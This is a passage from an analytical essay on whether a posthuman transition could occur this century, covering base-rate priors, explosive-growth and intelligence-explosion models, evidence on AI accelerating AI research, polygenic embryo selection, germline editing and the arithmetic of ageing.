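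The argument MacAskill considers the best for the hinge claim has the same gap. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be temporary, which makes our time unusual. But the argument doesn't favour this century over others in the next few thousand years.

People could also become posthuman without settling the galaxy. They might live for a thousand years, or as software, and never leave the solar system. So someone who is sure that nobody will settle the galaxy can still expect posthumans. To rule posthumans out, they would have to expect one of Bostrom's other futures: extinction, endless collapse or a lasting plateau.

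### Where to start counting

The simplest prior for the transition is uniform, meaning that each century is equally likely to contain it. If the transition will happen in exactly one of the next 10,000 centuries, the chance that it happens in ours is 1 in 10,000. But the number of centuries is arbitrary, and with a million the chance would be 1 in a million.

A uniform prior makes sense for a record, such as the hottest day there will ever be, which could fall at any time. It makes less sense for a first occurrence, because something that happens early can't happen for the first time later. Suppose the transition had a 5% chance of happening in any century, provided it hadn't happened already. The chance that it happens in the next century would then be 5%, in the one after that 4.75%, and in the hundredth about 0.03%. For all 10,000 centuries to be equally likely, the chance of the transition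 in a century, given that it hadn't happened yet, would have to start at 1 in 10,000 and climb to certainty in the last century, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

Laplace's rule of succession is better suited to events that have never happened before. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance *h* in every century, and that all values of *h* from 0 to 1 are initially equally likely. The probability of *n* centuries without the event is the average of (1 − *h*)^*n* over those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). For *n* + 1 centuries it is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that, after *n* centuries without the event, the next century also passes without it. That chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that the event happens in the next century is 1/(*n* + 2).

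| Start of the count | Centuries without a transition | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Farming | about 100 | about 1% |
| Industrial Revolution | 2 or 3 | 20% to 25% |

Someone who doesn't trust any theory of what would cause a transition might start the record with the first *Homo sapiens*. This uses our species' whole history, but it treats a century of the Ice Age as just as good a test as the twentieth century. That is hard to accept for anything that requires a laboratory. Nobody could have edited a gene 50,000 years ago, so we can learn little about the next hundred years from the fact that nobody did.

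Starting with the Industrial Revolution makes sense if posthumans would come from sustained, large-scale research, which hardly existed before then. But with so few centuries of data, the answer depends mostly on the starting assumption about *h*. The rule gives 50% with no observations, and still gives 25% after two uneventful centuries. Applying it in the same way to time travel would also give 25%.

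Counting lives instead of centuries, on the grounds that more people usually means more inventors, gives a figure in between. At least 100 billion people have already lived. If ten billion more are born in the next hundred years, they will make up about 9% of the new total. With numbers this large, Laplace's rule puts the chance of a transition in that period at roughly the same percentage.

Ord proposed a similar prior in reply to MacAskill's post. His version, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values of *h* near 0 and 1 and gives 1/(2*n* + 2), which is 0.025% for the longest count and 13% to 17% for the shortest. MacAskill objects that the answer depends too much on the choice of reference class, and that a person using this method would have expected the most influential people to have lived already. The second objection is serious for the long count, because by Laplace's rule the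 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a transition was only 1 in 2,001. It is weaker for the short count, where the chance was one in three or four.

Starting the count with industrialization seems closer to the truth, because the technologies in question all depend on modern science, but 25% is too high for an event that may not be possible. Giving the longest and shortest counts equal weight would yield 10% to 13%.

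### How much evidence would it take?

The table shows the Bayes factor needed to raise each prior to a given probability. The top row uses MacAskill's more generous prior, which is for a claim about influence. The last column uses Karnofsky's odds for transformative AI by 2100.

| Prior | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach two in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 100 million | 200 million |
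| 1 in 10,000 (uniform) | 1,100 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.05% (*Homo sapiens*) | 220 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 1% (farming) | 11 | 100 | 200 |
| 20% to 25% (Industrial Revolution) | none | 3 to 4 | 6 to 8 |

If the evidence multiplies the odds by 100, as in MacAskill's post, the uniform prior rises to about 1%, the *Homo sapiens* prior to 5% and the farming prior to 50%. The industrial prior would rise to about 96%, but that figure counts some of the evidence twice, because anyone who starts with the Industrial Revolution has already used the speed of modern progress to choose the starting point. The remaining evidence would multiply the odds by less than 100.

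Whether 100 is the right figure depends on how often people would see equally good evidence in a century without a transition. For a sense of living in momentous times, 1% is surely too low, since early Christians and the people of the Reformation could have felt the same as Li Si. More specific evidence could be much stronger, since nobody in 1600 could point to a machine that did original research, or to an old animal that a drug had made young again. If Karnofsky's PASTA existed and was doing the work of human scientists, that could justify a factor of thousands, enough to overcome any prior in the table except the first. A forecast that someone will soon build it is much weaker evidence, because people can make such forecasts in any century.

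## How could centuries of change fit into a few decades?

For most of history, technology improved slowly because few people were alive to improve it. Economists who study very long-run growth describe a loop in which new ideas make it possible to support more people, who then have more ideas. The loop stopped working in the nineteenth century. The main argument for a fast transition is that AI could restart the loop, with software in place of the extra people.

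### People and ideas

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky illustrates the loop with a tiny economy. Two people grow two units of food, just enough for both. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so it rises to eight units and can support eight people. Each of the eight then has an idea. The easy ideas are gone by then, so each new one raises the harvest by only half, but together the eight ideas raise it to 205 units.

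Ideas can drive such a loop because everyone can use the same idea at once. Each farmer needs a plough, but the plough only has to be invented once.

The loop also requires populations to grow as societies get richer. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, says that this link broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. New ideas kept raising output, but the extra output raised incomes instead of increasing the population. Since 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year, and maintaining that rate has required more and more researchers. Davidson thinks stagnation is quite possible as population growth slows.

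He thinks the opposite is possible too. AI systems like Karnofsky's PASTA would restore the link, because more output would pay for more copies. A child takes twenty years or more to become a scientist, but a new copy could start work as soon as a computer was available to run it. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, so that the economy doubles in under three years. He calls this plausible by 2100 but "far from certain".

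### The equation

A single equation can describe the loop:

dA/dt = cA^(1+*e*)

*A* is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and *c* is a constant. The growth rate, *g*, is dA/dt divided by *A*, which equals cA^*e*. If *e* is zero, technology grows by the same percentage every year. If *e* is above zero, every advance raises that percentage, and if *e* is below zero, every advance lowers it.

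When *e* is above zero, technology in theory becomes infinite after 1/(*e* × *g*) years, where *g* is the current growth rate. At 2% growth and *e* = 0.5, that takes 100 years. The first doubling takes 29 years, the next 21 and the one after that 15. Each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into the 100 years.

The table shows the level of technology, starting from 1 today, with the yearly growth rate in brackets.

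| Years from now | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0 | *e* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 (4%) | 2.7 (2%) | 2.3 (1.3%) |
| 90 | 100 (20%) | 6 (2%) | 3.6 (1.1%) |
| 99 | 10,000 (200%) | 7.2 (2%) | 4.0 (1%) |

At a constant 2% growth rate, a hundredfold rise takes 230 years. With *e* = 0.5, it takes 90 years, and the next hundredfold rise takes only nine. Growth in the fiftieth year would be 4%, which is fast for a rich country but not strange.

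*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a version of this equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. The early data are rough guesses, and growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman's projections imply that *e* is about 0.56 and that the economy should have been growing by over 6% a year in 2019, but it took from 2000 to 2019 to double, an average of less than 4% a year. Using the actual rate in the formula moves the date of infinite output to the late 2060s.

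In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues similarly projected, apparently as a joke, that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Their curve fitted the past well, but it depended on a link between wealth and births that was already failing. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

No real economy can become infinite. Roodman points out that inventions take time to spread, and in one of his simulations the booming economy uses up its natural resources and collapses. Faster growth would also reach the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy much sooner than 2% growth would. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, gives about 250 years for an economy that doubles every year and 20 for one that doubles every month. These physical limits rule out the top of the growth curve, but they don't rule out a hundredfold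 increase, which would be enough to change human life enormously.

### Harder ideas

Whether *e* is above zero depends on how much harder new ideas become to find and how many extra researchers each advance funds. Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists conclude, in a passage that the essayist Gwern reproduces, that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing steadily. At 2% growth, income doubles every 35 years, so each doubling of income requires research effort to grow more than sixfold. If a society that became twice as rich hired only twice as many researchers, *e* would be negative and growth would fade.

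A society with capable AI might do much better than that, because it could reinvest its output in machines that do the work. In Roodman's example, an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, which doubles output, and doubles its technology, which doubles output again. It then has four times as much to invest, and in the next round output rises ninefold. He finds that growth in such an economy can explode even when ideas are getting harder to find. If machines could do every job, they could build more machines and expand the economy without any new ideas, and each new idea would raise the rate of expansion.

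The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in returns to investment reverses the outcome of these models. Output reaches infinity in finite time if returns are slightly increasing, and growth slows down if they are slightly diminishing. This is mathematically true, but it matters less for this century than it seems to. At 2% growth and *e* = 0.01, infinity is 5,000 years away, and nobody could tell such an economy from an ordinary one for many generations. An explosion by 2100 requires *e* to be well above zero.

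### Smooth acceleration or sudden jumps?

Roodman tested his curve by fitting it to the data up to a given date and checking whether it predicted the next data point. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 each fell in the top tenth of the model's predicted distribution, so the Industrial Revolution looks more like a break with the past than part of a smooth curve.

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into "growth modes", each with its own steady pace. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming made growth nearly 300 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. If a new mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

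Two past jumps in the growth rate are too few to predict when a third will come. But if growth changes in jumps, the rate can stay level until shortly before the next one, so a century of steady 2% growth is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky (2021) concludes that the case for explosive growth is slightly weaker, but still stands, if history is a series of growth modes separated by such jumps.

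The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the broader claim that progress speeds up because people use each generation of technology to build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In a 2001 essay he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Much of his evidence comes from computing. Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, replies that computing is exceptional. Crop yields, engines and lighting have improved by a few percent a year at most, and Smil thinks the greatest burst of invention came in the decades before the First World War. Roodman adds that aeronautics progressed much less in the half century after the first Moon landing and the first commercial flights of the Boeing 747 than in the half century before.

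Smil's objection seems right about the historical record. Bostrom's remark that an abrupt transition could still be far off is also a problem for Kurzweil, because a chart of computing power shows when a given amount of computing will become affordable, not when someone will use it to build a machine that can do research.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a loop that runs through AI alone. An "ultraintelligent machine", he wrote, "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. This loop could run faster than the economic loop because its product is software. A better way to train AI can spread through a company overnight, while extra factories and power stations take years to build. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and robots every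 one to four years, and that robots take longer to make more robots than AI takes to improve AI.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reply that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the loop might run short of something else it needs, such as computing power. Experiments use a great deal of it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than on the final training of its products. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. Some things also have limited room for improvement. If software already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, even a superintelligence can only double that speed.

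In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that rapid change doesn't require Good's loop. Once AI can stand in for human researchers, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in about a decade, even if AI doesn't improve itself, the available computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly than now. Forethought's summary of the paper, published under the same title, says that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 20-fold a year. Even at half the present rate of improvement, MacAskill and Moorhouse write, that total could overtake the work of all human researchers combined and then grow another millionfold within a decade.

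The figure from Bloom and his colleagues gives a rough check on this. If research effort must double every 13 years, a century of ordinary progress ends with about 200 times as much effort as it began with. Fitting that century into a decade takes ten times as much effort at every stage, assuming that twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. That brings the requirement to about 2,000 times today's effort, so a millionfold increase would be far more than enough. The doubtful assumption is that AI can stand in for human researchers, because a research project involves more than thinking.

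### The slowest task

Suppose a project takes nine months of reading, coding and writing and one month of waiting for an experiment. If AI cuts the nine months to nothing, the project takes one month instead of ten. At that rate, a century of research would fit into a decade. But if the experiment takes five of the ten months, AI can at most double the speed of research, however clever it is. Medical research is an obvious example, because it has to wait for people to fall ill or stay well.

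In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that change will be slow. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products and from getting people to use them. They think only the first step can move at the speed of AI laboratories. Self-driving cars needed many years of careful testing on real roads, because errors there can kill. They also use Cowen's example of electricity, which factory owners couldn't take full advantage of until they had redesigned buildings and retrained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for the same reasons. Local opposition can also slow change. Cunningham and colleagues report, for example, that at least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026.

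In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the logic of the slowest task to the whole economy. They treat every kind of work as essential, so even an infinite amount of one kind can't make up for a shortage of another. In a simple version with two equal tasks, making one infinitely productive only doubles total output. Computers can calculate almost instantly, but Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide what to calculate.

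They tested this idea against American data. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, even with better machines for the tasks already automated. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in which year, a step they call "heroic". In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry.

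Jones and Tonetti's second result is also the best reply to them. In their model, slow tasks delay explosive growth only until machines can do the last of those tasks, so their disagreement with the optimists is mainly about when that will be. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. The dates in these models are also unstable. In early March, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cited Jones and Tonetti's paper for a growth explosion that might become visible some time after 2100. The version of their paper from the end of that month includes a scenario in which growth explodes around 2060, and a warning on its first page that the numbers may change again.

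Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for hospitals and courts, but weaker for AI companies. A company can use its own model to write code as soon as the model works, without a regulator's permission. So early acceleration is most plausible in software and mathematics, with medicine and manufacturing following more slowly. That would favour digital routes to a posthuman condition over biological ones, at least at first.

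### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop inside AI research could sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Suppose a new model scores one point higher, and using it raises research effort by *x*%. They assume, from past growth rates, that *x*% more effort eventually makes algorithms *x*% better. Algorithms that are 1% better raise the score by about 0.065 points, so one point leads to another only if *x* is at least 15. In the earlier equation, *e* is zero at that threshold and positive above it.

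Their rough estimate of *x* is 9. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's best coding model of early 2025. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff went from little or no measurable benefit to saying that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, one point leads to about 0.6 of a point, which leads to about a third of a point, and the effect dies away. To reach the threshold, where each point leads to another full point, the productivity gain would have had to be roughly tenfold.

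The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. A wider survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. But each point may be worth more now than in 2025, which an average over the whole period would not show.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The 15% figure assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite one recent estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% in their formula. A fourfold gain would then already be enough for the loop to sustain itself, but a twofold gain would not. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips. Two of the group work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Their paper, METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), calls the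 calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Anthropic's own figures have risen steeply. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from pasting in short snippets to having agents edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report from the same study that Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But progress may not have grown as much as the amount of code, and Anthropic sells Claude. A comparison of research decisions is more relevant. Claude beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

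OpenAI has published figures on how much AI its researchers use. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces a chart showing the median researcher's AI use rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. The chart measures spending, so it shows only that OpenAI thinks the help is worth paying for. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if research spending rose without a matching rise in progress, that would be a sign of falling returns.

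Direct tests of AI research have produced less impressive results. METR based one on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In that contest, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%, and the models made only small contributions. The test was hard because they started from a version that experts had already refined heavily. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit in an orchard. Such agents could make large early gains, but those gains would be weak evidence that they can make harder discoveries.

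A visible surge in progress wouldn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a virus. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Progress can be rapid below 1 if companies keep adding money and chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Estimating it requires data that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of their research budgets that these companies spend on running AI.

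## How fast can genes and ageing be changed?

Even if AI speeds up research, bodies still grow and age at their own pace. A child born with altered genes needs about twenty years to grow up, and nobody can show that a drug lets people live to 150 until someone taking it reaches that age. Some parents already choose among their embryos by predicted traits, but editing many genes in an embryo is still hypothetical. In 2026, doctors for the first time gave a patient genes meant to make old cells young again.

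### Choosing an embryo

In vitro fertilization (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants that each have a small effect. The parents then pick the embryo with the highest score. The couple might have had the same child by chance, because the procedure doesn't change any DNA.

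The average gain in IQ over a randomly chosen embryo is:

gain = *k* × 15 × √*R* / √2

Here *k* is how far, in standard deviations, the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. *R* is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains, so 15 × √*R* is the spread of the predictions across the population. The formula divides by √2 because siblings have half as much genetic variance among them as unrelated people. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance, 1.54 × 15 × √0.10 / √2 is about 5 points.

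| Variance explained | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 19% | 5 | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| 33% | 7 | 9 | 15 | 20 |

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of formula on simulated embryos. Its genetic score for IQ explained only 4.3% of the variance. Selecting the top-scoring embryo gained about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos, the typical number in an IVF cycle, and about 3 with ten. Going from ten embryos to 1,000 would only about double the gain (the paper's simplified formula gives 1.7 times).

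The gain is also an average, and individual children vary widely around it. Karavani and colleagues work through a case with average parents, ten embryos and a much better score that explains 15% of the variance. Even if the parents' IQs and the score together captured everything genes contribute, the child's IQ could be anywhere from 88 to 125, and one child in four would fall below the population average. They also looked at real families with about ten adult children each. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the best score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

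### How good are the newer scores?

In September 2026 the American start-up Nucleus Genomics announced a score that it says separates the best and worst of ten embryos by 14 IQ points. Parents who don't use the score would get an average embryo, so the gain from using it is half of that. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) notes that the company's white paper gives a gain of about 7 points for ten embryos and 5 for five. The formula for the expected gain gives the same numbers if the score explains 19% of the variance, which is the figure Nucleus reports from comparing siblings. The arithmetic is therefore correct, but whether the score explains that much of the variance remains an open question.

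Polygenic scores usually predict worse within families than across a population. Part of a score's apparent accuracy comes from ancestry, or from the kind of home that parents with certain genes provide. Siblings share both, so neither helps tell one embryo from another. Emily Merchant of UC Davis gives the example of a score for educational attainment that explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. If the variance explained by an IQ score also fell by two thirds, the 5-point gain from ten embryos would shrink to 3. Geneticists try to remove the effect of ancestry statistically, but *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy* reports that the standard adjustment doesn't reliably close the gap.

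In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev uses a large study of siblings to estimate that a polygenic score could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families. At that limit, selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 6 IQ points, which is less than the average difference of 8 points when the same person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart.

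Nucleus claims more than Gusev's maximum, but both figures could be right because Nucleus raised its figure to allow for the unreliability of the short test it used, while Gusev's maximum appears to apply to test scores as measured. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern assumed that common variants could explain 33% of the variation and got a maximum of 9 points. That estimate predates the sibling study and now looks too generous.

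The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The professional body for American fertility doctors concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. Carmi Lab points out that the scores work considerably worse for people of non-European descent, that choosing for several traits at once reduces the gain in each, and that higher IQ is genetically correlated with risks of anorexia and autism. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that a full cycle costs $50,000 to $200,000 and that hundreds of children had been born after such screening by 2025.

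Whether the gain is 3 points or 9 hardly matters to the posthuman question, because neither would produce anyone outside the present human range, except perhaps in a family already at the top of it.

### One generation at a time

Selection could continue when the child grows up and has embryos, but that takes about 25 years. A family that started in 2027 could choose again in 2052 and 2077. If each selection added 7 points, the first child's grandchild, born in 2077, would be 21 points ahead, roughly the difference between an average student and a very good one.

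The cognitive threshold for a posthuman condition is an IQ of around 225 for a large share of the population. A family starting at the average IQ of 100 would need 18 generations, or 450 years, to gain the required 125 points at 7 points per generation. This estimate is optimistic because each round of selection uses up some of the variation that the next round needs. Effects measured among ordinary people also may not keep adding up at IQ levels no one has ever reached.

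Eggs and sperm grown from other cells could shorten the wait. Researchers have made eggs from stem cells in mice, and the start-up Conception is trying to turn human blood cells into eggs. An unlimited supply of eggs would help somewhat by itself, since choosing from 1,000 embryos gives twice the gain of choosing from ten. The larger effect would come from not having to wait for each generation to grow up. A laboratory could take cells from the best embryo, grow eggs or sperm from them, combine these with eggs or sperm grown from another family's best embryo, and choose again. If each round took one year and still yielded 7 points, the 18 rounds would take 18 years.

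Some futurists want to add gene editing and artificial wombs to screening and lab-grown eggs and sperm. Michigan Public (2026) says they call this combination the "Gattaca Stack", after a 1997 film about a genetic caste system. But a laboratory that ran many rounds in a row would rely on a score that nobody had checked against a living person since the first round. Small errors would build up, including any unnoticed harm to health, and the result would first be tested in a child. A careful programme would have to wait for some of the children to grow up, which would bring back most of the delay.

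### Editing the embryo

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so descendants inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited to make them immune to HIV. He went to prison, and many scientists called for a moratorium.

He had aimed to change a single trait with a known gene, but most traits depend on thousands of variants. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated what would happen if someone could edit many variants at once. The table shows the lifetime risk of five diseases before and after ten edits.

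| Disease | Unedited | After ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

Five edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. The effects are so large because some protective variants are rare, so nearly everyone has two copies of the riskier version and would benefit from an edit. Embryo selection can only choose among variants the parents already have, and Visscher and colleagues say a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by even one standard deviation.

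The weakest assumption behind these figures is that every variant associated with a disease causes it. Many variants merely sit close to the real cause on the chromosome. If the two most important of the ten variants for coronary disease were not causal, the risk would fall about tenfold instead of 32-fold. Editing tools also sometimes cut in the wrong place. A variant that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another, and large changes to a trait are likely to be harmful on average, since natural selection has kept variants with large effects rare. Visscher and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the technique speculative. They think editing tens or hundreds of causal variants might become possible in about 30 years, in the mid-2050s.

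A person with ten edits against Alzheimer's disease wouldn't necessarily be posthuman. An estimated one person in two billion has all ten protective variants naturally, so a few of these people may be alive today. A person with many sets of such edits, against every major disease of old age, would be a better candidate.

Intelligence would be much harder to change, because a typical variant shifts a trait by no more than about 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. Raising IQ by 15 points would therefore take at least 100 correct edits, and raising it by 125 points would take more than 800. Engineered editing tools have so far managed dozens. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo scores, says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". He has a commercial reason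 to prefer selecting embryos to editing them, but Visscher and colleagues, who have no such reason, are no more optimistic about the near future.

The law is another obstacle. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and many other countries forbid such pregnancies. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two partner bodies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. Some companies are preparing anyway. Unzyme Laboratories' *Polygenic Embryo Scoring*, a company blog scornful of the whole industry, names Preventive, which has announced plans for gene-edited babies, and Bootstrap Bio, which is reportedly raising money and interested in enhancing intelligence. A ban might not hold everywhere. In one international survey that Visscher and colleagues cite, 64%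 of respondents in India favoured germline editing for intelligence, far more than in any other country.

Editing the cells of people already alive avoids the wait for a new generation and much of the legal difficulty, and regulators have approved one such treatment, for sickle cell disease. This kind of editing works best when a single gene has a large effect and doctors can reach the right tissue. The brain is hard to reach and has finished most of its development by adulthood, so the approach is more promising for improving health than intelligence.

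### The arithmetic of ageing

Bostrom's figure of 1,000 years for someone who kept a 20-year-old's risk of death comes from dividing one by that risk, which is 0.1% a year. In a town that always had 1,000 people, each with this risk, an average of one person would die and one newcomer would arrive each year, so people would stay for an average of 1,000 years. Half of people with this risk would be dead after about 690 years, and a little over a third would live past 1,000.

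From about age 30, the risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would be a huge medical achievement, but it would add only about eight years of life, because people would reach each level of risk eight years later. Cutting the risk by 90% would add about 27 years. Extending life much further would require stopping the doubling.

The next table assumes a risk of 0.1% at age 30 and shows what would happen if the risk stopped rising at various ages.

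| Age when risk stops rising | Yearly risk | Average years left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 46 | 0.4% | 250 |
| 62 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 78 | 6.4% | 16 |

A treatment that only stopped ageing would do little for old people. A 78-year-old would live to 94 on average, which is about what a healthy 78-year-old might hope for now. To live very long lives, people already past middle age would have to be made biologically younger.

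### Will anyone live much longer this century?

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* in 2024 that radical life extension this century is implausible. They studied the eight longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019 and found that improvements in life expectancy had slowed overall. They don't expect more than 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100. Much of this is because the risk of death keeps doubling with age. Once most people survive to 80, curing one disease gives them only a few years before another kills them.

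*Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* makes the same point about the United States, where yearly growth in life expectancy has fallen from about 0.3% to about 0.05%. It estimates that average life expectancy there will take more than 200 years to reach 100, but at 0.05% a year it would take over 500. Recent American figures include deaths from overdoses and a pandemic, however, so they are a poor guide to what medicine can do.

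Olshansky and his colleagues make an exception if someone finds a way to slow ageing itself. Optimists are counting on this exception, and they have some evidence from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts that silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) points out that drugs such as rapamycin extend the maximum lifespan of animals, and that medicine has so far treated the diseases of old people one by one instead of slowing the ageing behind them. He may be right that the record human lifespan of 122 years isn't a fixed limit, but treatments that work in short-lived animals such as worms, which live for a few weeks, may do much less in a species that already lives for eight decades.

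The biologist Aubrey de Grey thinks a modest success would be enough to start with. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) describes a radio debate in which the ageing researcher David Sinclair assured the bioethicist Leon Kass, a bioconservative, that medicine could extend life by only 30% or so. Kass replied that modest success in science often leads to much more, and de Grey sided with him. People who gained 20 or 30 years from the first treatments would live to receive better ones, and so on. If medicine adds at least a year to their remaining life expectancy every year, they have reached what de Grey calls escape velocity. Ray Kurzweil expects people who take good care of themselves to reach it by the early 2030s. De Grey has said that the first people to live 1,000 years are already alive, a claim that *Ethics of a long life* treats as speculation that distracts from nearer problems.

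Because the risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, the risk at each age would have to fall by about 8% a year for someone's risk to stay level as they grow older. In rich countries it has fallen by roughly 1% or 2% a year at older ages. Kurzweil's date therefore requires progress to speed up at least fourfold within a few years, and a single large trial can take that long.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a reason to expect such a jump in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and says this might double the human lifespan to 150. He calls a doubling "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. That comparison is weak, since much of the earlier gain came from saving children, who could then live an ordinary lifespan. The compression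 argument is better. If research went ten times faster and death rates also fell ten times faster, an annual fall of 1% or 2% would become 10% or 20%, well above the 8% needed. But past falls came largely from less smoking and better treatment of heart disease and high blood pressure, and more of either would not stop ageing. For Amodei's prediction to come true, AI would have to find something new, and people would then have to test it on bodies that still age at the normal rate.

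### The first trial of cellular reprogramming

The most direct attempt to make cells younger is reprogramming. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same DNA but use different parts of it, and this pattern becomes disordered with age. Four genes, known as the Yamanaka factors, can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Researchers hope that briefly switching on some of these genes will restore a youthful pattern while the cell keeps its specialised type.

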